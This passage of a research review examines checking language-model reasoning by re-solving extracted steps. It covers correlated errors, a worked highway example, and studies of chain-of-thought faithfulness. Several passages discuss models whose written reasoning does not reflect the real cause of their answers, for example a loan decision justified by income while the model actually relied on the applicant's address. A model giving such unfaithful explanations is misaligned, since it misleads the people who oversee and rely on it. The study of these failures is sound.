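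Liu examined the six GPQA errors. Two were correct answers that the grading program had rejected because of their format. In a third, all four models gave an enthalpy of 1,900 kJ per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram, which is a difference in units rather than a shared misconception. The other three look like real shared mistakes. For example, all four models associated an absorption line with the 21-centimetre line of hydrogen, when the expected answer was cold interstellar gas. Grading problems may have affected more than these six answers, because the panel's overall accuracy on GPQA was only 36.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone scored 63% on 48 GPQA questions in the study by 53 prompt-writers.

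Using different models reduced the overlap in errors. The correlation between errors in two attempts was 0.68 for repeated samples of one model, 0.52 for different Qwen models and 0.47 for models from different families. On AIME 2024, a vote among the four models was right on 70.0% of the problems, while 32 samples from Qwen3-235B reached 43.3%. Part of this gain came from including stronger models, and after adjusting for that, Liu found a gain of 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points, or about four or five problems out of thirty. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the adjusted gain almost disappeared.

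Agreement among repeated samples from one model ranked answers by reliability better than agreement across a panel of models did. On AIME 2024, the AUROC of agreement was 0.10 to 0.13 lower across models than within one model. A panel can therefore choose better answers even though its level of agreement is a poorer confidence score. A step score needs to be useful both for choosing answers and for estimating their reliability.

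How often a second model repeats the first one's errors depends heavily on which model is chosen. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives figures for four pairs of models on GPQA. Among pairs of samples with at least one wrong answer, both models gave the same wrong answer in 2.1% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the models. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), even seemingly odd mistakes in everyday reasoning recurred across models.

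Suppose a model writes 1,000 reasoning steps, of which 20 contain self-consistent errors and the rest are right. Re-solving each step with the same model would find almost none of the errors. If a second model repeats 10% of the errors and disagrees with 5% of the right steps, it finds 18 errors and raises 49 false alarms. If it repeats 40% of the errors, it finds 12 and raises the same number of false alarms. A weaker second model would raise more false alarms, which fits the mixed results when GPT-3.5 checked GPT-4.

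### From whole answers to single steps

All these experiments sampled whole answers, while re-solving samples the answer to one sub-question with the earlier steps fixed. Re-solving will probably still produce some of the same errors. The trivia and science questions that Tan and colleagues used have short answers and need little reasoning, so they resemble sub-questions more than competition problems do. Fixing the earlier steps also removes many of the ways two attempts could differ.

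A recurring final answer often implies a recurring step. Suppose a model can reach the wrong area $9\pi/4$ only through the false equation at step 4 of the circle problem. If all fifteen samples end in $9\pi/4$, all fifteen contain the false equation, and a re-solve of step 4 would probably repeat it. The inference fails if different mistakes lead to the same final answer, or if the narrower sub-question makes the model calculate more carefully.

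On the other hand, many wrong steps may be chance errors that don't recur in every sample. According to *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model's uncertainty about its next tokens rises sharply where its reasoning first goes wrong. Another attempt at such a point is more likely to produce something different. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) concerns factual mistakes that a model makes in one chain but not in others. Its training method identifies these mistakes by finding contradictions between each step and the reasoning in other samples.

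*Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) comes closer to measuring steps. It represents 1,000 solutions as graphs of connected steps and measures how much of their structure they share. Correct solutions overlapped more than incorrect ones, and agreement among solutions was also a useful signal on PRM800K, a collection of GPT-4 solutions in which people had graded every step. These results support the assumption that wrong steps vary more on average. However, the paper doesn't show how many wrong steps hardly vary, and it compares freely written solutions rather than repeated answers to a fixed sub-question.

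The puzzle experiments repeated single steps directly. Meyerson and colleagues found that the number of undecided moves in the million-move Tower of Hanoi fell exponentially after the first three rounds of voting, as expected if most errors were random slips. But in Checkers Jumping, GPT-5.2's votes agreed unanimously on wrong answers even when the prompt stated the complete strategy, which shows that single steps can have self-consistent errors too.

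Nobody yet knows how often errors in ordinary chains of thought recur in every sample. Researchers could measure this by taking chains in which people have marked the first wrong step, having the model that wrote each chain re-solve that step fifteen times, and counting how often all fifteen attempts repeat the same wrong sub-answer. No published study seems to have done this.

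## What single cases show about decomposition and comparison

One has to read individual cases to tell whether a low step score came from a mistake in the reasoning or an error in extracting the steps, because averages over many problems don't show this. Shi and colleagues print one case in detail, with the original chain of thought, six extracted steps, and the re-solves and rating for each step.

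### The missing stretch of highway

The problem comes from the hardest level of MATH, and the model is GPT-4.1-nano. A highway has exits numbered from 1 to 50. Exits 41 and 50 are 100 km apart, and each exit is at least 6 km from the next. The task is to find the greatest possible distance between exits 47 and 48. That segment is one of nine between exits 41 and 50, and it is longest when the other eight are 6 km each, which leaves 100 − 48 = 52 km.

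The model correctly lists all nine segments and calculates that they need at least 54 km, which leaves 46 km to distribute. Adding those 46 km to the 6 km minimum would have given the correct answer, 52 km. Instead, the model adds up the segments again and leaves out the one from exit 46 to exit 47. It allows 30 km for five segments before exit 47 and 12 km for two after exit 48, so it answers 100 − 42 = 58 km, which would put exits 46 and 47 in the same place.

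Self-Refine didn't help. When the model criticised its solution, it found the correct 52 km but then multiplied it by 100/106 for no good reason, which gave about 49 km.

Socratic Self-Refine produced these steps, with the sub-questions shortened here:

| Step | Sub-question | Sub-answer | Five re-solves | Matches | Rating (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many segments are there? | 9 | 9, 9, 9, NA, NA | 3 | 4 |
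| 2 | How long are they in total at 6 km each? | 54 | 54 km every time | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | How much of the 100 km is left over? | 46 | 46 km every time | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | How many segments are there, and which? | A list of all nine | The same nine every time | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | How long are all the segments except 47–48, at 6 km each? | 8 | 48 km every time | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | How long can segment 47–48 be? | 52 | 38, 46, 52, 52, 52 | 3 | 4 |

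The model's mistake isn't in step 5, which Shi and colleagues present as the point where the method finds the inconsistency, and step 6 already contains the right answer. In the printed chain, the other segments add up to 42 km, so a faithful extraction would have recorded 42 at step 5 and 58 at step 6. The extracted 8 is the correct number of other segments, recorded in place of their total length.

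The steps may come from a later round, after the model had corrected its solution to 52. The rewrite that follows them supports this, since it describes the corrected reasoning as one that "aligns with the previous conclusion". In that case, the score of 0 flagged an extraction fault in a correct solution. The model may instead have extracted the steps from the printed chain and corrected the answer as it did so. The example doesn't label its rounds, so readers can't tell which happened. Either way, 58 had disappeared before the printed re-solves began, so the printed scores can't have revealed the missing segment, although scores from an unprinted earlier round might have.

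The method would probably have caught the mistake if the extraction had been faithful. All five re-solves gave 48 km, so a sub-answer of 42 would also have scored 0. But if the sub-question for step 5 had been worded to ask for the total length of the five segments before exit 47, the re-solves would have given 30 km and confirmed the step, because the miscount would have been part of the question.

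The prompt for step 6 gave the total length of the other segments as 8, so the answer that follows from the earlier steps is 100 − 8 = 92 km, but none of the five re-solves gave it. Three gave 52, so the model either took the 8 as a number of segments or ignored it and solved the problem afresh. One gave 38, probably from 46 − 8, which would mean that the false premise affected one re-solve out of five. The score at step 6 is therefore weak evidence of whether 52 follows from the earlier steps, which is what conditional correctness requires.

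The rewrite reaches 52 km but misidentifies the error. It describes the mistake as counting eight segments between exits 41 and 50 instead of nine, but that miscount appears in neither the printed chain nor the extracted steps. Its list of segments to keep at 6 km again omits the one from exit 46 to exit 47. The total is right only because the count a few lines later includes that segment.

### Ratings that don't match the count

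Three of the six ratings differ from what the matching formula would give. Steps 1 and 6 each have three matches out of five, which the formula scores as 3, but the model rated both 4. It also gave a 4 to step 4, where all the re-solves agreed with the sub-answer. A rating of 4 can therefore mean either full agreement or a three-to-two split.

At step 4, the model may have objected because the sub-answer lists the segments without giving their number, while the re-solves do both. Such differences in wording may also have contributed to GPT-5's losses on non-numerical questions.

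The two NA entries at step 1 probably stand for replies the program couldn't extract an answer from. The step should get a 3 if they count as mismatches and a 5 if the program ignores them, but the model gave it a 4. The rating prompt doesn't mention failed replies.

None of this affected which step the program chose, because step 5 had the lowest score under any rule. But if the extraction had correctly recorded 48 km for step 5, steps 1, 4 and 6 would have tied for the lowest score. The program could then have picked step 4, where the re-solves agreed completely.

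*FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on whether a fixed rule works better than a rating, though it uses a different kind of check. It splits difficult search questions into separate requirements. A model checks each proposed answer against every requirement using retrieved documents, and labels each requirement "supported", "contradicted" or "not found". The researchers compared two ways of scoring an answer from these labels. In one, a program counted the supported requirements, and in the other, the model read the labels and chose a number. Across two models and two collections of 200 questions, the count was equally accurate in two of the four comparisons and better by 0.5 and 2 points in the others.

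These differences are small, and how missing results were treated mattered more. Counting "not found" as support lowered accuracy in all four cases, by 2 to 10 points. When steps are re-solved, a model could still decide whether each new answer matches the old one, while a program counts the results and applies a fixed rule to failed replies.

### A factorisation that doesn't exist

In the factoring example from earlier sections, the fault is in the sub-question itself. The full problem is to find the distance from the point $(x, y)$ to the origin, given $x + y = 13$ and $xy = 24$. The model turns this into $x^2 - 13x + 24 = 0$, and the sub-question is to factorise the quadratic. This can't be done in whole numbers because the discriminant, $13^2 - 4\cdot 24 = 73$, isn't a perfect square.

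All three re-solves in the diagram look for whole-number factors anyway. One repeats the original factors, 3 and 8, in the opposite order, which a program comparing the text character by character would count as a different answer. Whichever pair won a vote, the distance would be wrong: about 8.5 for 3 and 8, 7.2 for 4 and 6, and 12.2 for 2 and 12. The correct distance doesn't require factoring at all:

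$$x^2+y^2=(x+y)^2-2xy=169-48=121,$$

so it is 11.

The disagreement correctly signals a problem, but fixing it requires changing the plan, and a vote can only choose among answers to the existing question. The model could still abandon the factoring when it rewrites the solution, but the remark in the rewriting prompt would steer it towards another pair of factors.

In both examples, few or none of the re-solves match the original sub-answer, but the step score doesn't capture whether the re-solves agree with each other. At step 5 of the highway problem, they all agree on a replacement, while in the factoring problem they vary widely. Agreement suggests that the model has a stable alternative, whereas wide variation suggests that the question is too hard or has no good answer. The published algorithm inserts the most common answer in both cases. A more cautious version could insert a replacement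 only if it has a clear majority, and otherwise have the model reconsider the sub-question. This wouldn't help if the model consistently gave the same wrong factors.

### How good the sub-questions are

Zhao, Chen and colleagues also checked 30 decompositions from each model by hand and found that all 30 from GPT-5-mini and 29 from Gemini-3-flash preserved the requirements of the original question. This is encouraging, but splitting a question into its requirements is easier than splitting a chain of thought, because the requirements are already in the question. A chain can contain detours, repetitions and mistakes, which the extraction has to preserve.

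Human reviewers then examined the checks on five right and five wrong answers from each model. Of the checks on wrong answers, 43.3% were labeled as supported for GPT-5-mini and 80.7% for Gemini-3-flash. The reviewers agreed with about 96% of all the labels, and their corrections only lowered these shares to about 42% and 76%, so wrong answers often do satisfy most of the requirements.

A wrong answer that fails only one requirement can therefore have a high average score. The average still works for choosing among candidates because a right answer should satisfy every requirement. When at least one of the sampled answers was right, Zhao, Chen and colleagues selected a right one 90.7% of the time with GPT-5-mini and 94.1% with Gemini-3-flash. Re-solving a single chain provides no other candidates to compare, so passing most steps is weak evidence that the answer is right.

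A failed check can also mean that the question is faulty. One benchmark question described the author of an article about an animated film as the winner of an architecture medal. The expected answer, *The Little Mermaid*, failed the check on the medal because the author and the medallist were different people with the same name. The method helped the researchers find ten such errors in 200 questions. A program that compared only final answers would have recorded most of them as wrong answers.

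Irrelevant sub-questions are harder to detect because their answers can be correct. *Confidence-guided Refinement Reasoning for Zero-shot Question Answering* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Would Bobby Jindal's high school mascot eat kibble?" Jindal, a former governor of Louisiana, attended a school whose mascot is a bulldog, so the expected answer is yes. The model answered correctly at first. It then generated five sub-questions: who Jindal is, what a high school mascot is, what kibble is, what mascots eat and how they eat. None covered which school he attended or what its mascot was. With these sub-questions and their answers in the prompt, most of the model's new answers were wrong.

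Re-solving probably wouldn't flag the step about kibble, because the model would define it as dry pet food every time. The definition is correct, but answering the question also requires the information about the bulldog.

Sub-questions can also make a model more confident without making it more accurate. Jang and colleagues measured confidence as the lowest probability of any token in the final answer. Adding sub-questions and their answers to the prompt raised confidence by an average of 0.11, while accuracy fell by 0.3%. They therefore replace the model's original answer only if the new one is more confident by a set margin. Re-solving may have a similar problem, since the prompts for later steps contain more sub-answers. If these raise the model's confidence, later steps will tend to get higher scores whether or not they are right.

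Asking the model to select the good sub-answers didn't reliably help. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, selection gave lower accuracy than using no sub-questions on two of five datasets, and higher accuracy than using all five sub-answers on only two.

An earlier study suggests that the best model for combining sub-answers depends on how capable the model that produced them is. *Decompose and Compare Consistency* (Yang, Yan and Agrawal, 2024) compared an image-reading model's direct answer with one made by combining its sub-answers. For the weakest of three models, agreement between the two answers was a better guide to correctness when a separate language model combined the sub-answers, perhaps because the weak model tended to confirm its own first answer. For the strongest, agreement was a better guide when the model combined its own sub-answers.

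### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Even a perfect extraction recovers only what the model wrote. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer. Agreement can't establish faithfulness because, as *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out, a consistent chain could be step-by-step reasoning or an explanation written to fit an answer the model had already reached.

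A stronger test is to change a written step and check whether the answer changes too. In the circle problem, one could replace $6x = x^2+y^2$ with $8x = x^2+y^2$. A model that relies on its written steps would then find an area of $16\pi$, while one that bypasses them would still answer $9\pi$.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, ran tests of this kind on a model built from the same base as Claude 1.3. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions to compare three ways of reasoning. The model wrote a plain chain of thought, wrote sub-questions and answers in one prompt, or used "factored decomposition", in which it answers each sub-question in a separate prompt without the original question. To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, a model using factored decomposition finds each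 band's founding year separately and then compares 1996 with 2004.

| Measure | Plain chain | Sub-questions in one prompt | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

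The second row is roughly the percentage of answers that changed when the researchers cut the reasoning short, averaged over the possible cutting points. For the third row, the model altered one step to include a mistake, continued from there and answered again. By these measures, factored decomposition made the answers depend most on the written steps, but it lowered accuracy by about four points. Writing sub-questions in a single prompt made the model more sensitive to planted mistakes but also more easily swayed by the user's suggestion.

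Re-solving each step doesn't automatically bring the benefits of factored decomposition. Socratic Self-Refine extracts the sub-questions after the model has answered with a plain chain of thought, so they don't affect how that answer is produced. Its re-solving prompts also include the original question. If a user writes "I think the answer is 58" in that question, the suggestion appears in every re-solving prompt, and the answers may agree because of it.

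These results are old, come from one model, and aren't direct observations of its internal reasoning. The planted-mistake test also has a drawback as a measure of quality, because a model that notices and corrects the mistake looks less faithful than one that follows it to a wrong answer.

### Recent evidence on steps that don't matter

The written steps seem to matter more when the task is harder for the model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took reasoning chains that had led to correct answers, planted a wrong step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, this led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy on the three was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

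Jia and Mu had inserted numerical mistakes in GSM8K and mostly verbal ones in the other two, so they also ran comparisons that matched the kind of mistake. Verbal mistakes led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, while numerical mistakes did so in 64.5% on the multistep arithmetic tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. Difficulty therefore mattered far more than the kind of mistake. Errors spread less often in a small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two earlier studies that similarly found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

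Jia and Mu conclude that models ignore their own reasoning on easy tasks. This is slightly overstated, because the model still writes the rest of the solution after the planted false step and may recalculate the correct value there. The experiment shows that the model often ignored one false step, but not that it could have managed without the chain of reasoning.

For newer models, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of individual steps. They slightly altered the numbers in a step, stopped the chain there and recorded how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well. If the two changes are $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_0$, the step's score is

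$$\frac{|\Delta_1|+|\Delta_0|}{2}.$$

A step that changes the probability from 0.88 to 0.90 in the first case and from 0.10 to 0.30 in the second would score 0.11. The researchers call steps that score 0.005 or less decorative. On MATH, decorative steps made up about 35% of the steps for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B. Most were intermediate calculations, the kind of step that re-solving checks best.

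The score is probably too low for essential early steps, because the model has to answer immediately after them, before it can work out the answer. But Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of the steps was removed, so many of those steps were dispensable.

Models can often reach the same answer without any one step of their reasoning. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), removing a single step changed Claude Opus 4.6-R's answer less than 2% of the time on 486 medical questions. But this would also happen if the reasoning stated each important point twice, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning as a whole was unnecessary.

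Reasoning models also tend to settle on an answer early. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that the probability of the final answer often jumps at a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and later steps leave it unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. Re-solving the later steps could still reveal mistakes in the text, but those mistakes wouldn't explain a wrong answer.

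### What the score is still good for

Whether unfaithful reasoning matters depends on what the user wants to know. Someone who wants to know whether $9\pi$ is the right area needs a sound derivation, even if the model found the answer another way. A step score can help check that derivation if the score's assumptions hold. Someone who wants to know why a model rejected a loan application needs the actual cause. If the model relied on the applicant's address but wrote a plausible argument about income, every step of that argument could score perfectly without revealing the real reason.

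A low score is also ambiguous if the chain isn't faithful, because it may correctly identify a mistake that had no effect on the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that reached correct answers despite errors in their written steps, possibly through computations they didn't write down. Correcting such a step would improve the explanation but could make a correct answer wrong.

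Re-solving the last step could reveal an answer that doesn't follow from the written reasoning. But the prompt includes the original question, so the model can bypass the earlier steps again, as it may have done at step 6 of the highway problem. Changing an earlier sub-answer before re-solving would test for this. If the prompt gave the total length of the other segments as 60 km instead of 48, a model that used the written steps would answer 40 km, while one that solved the problem from the original question would still answer 52.
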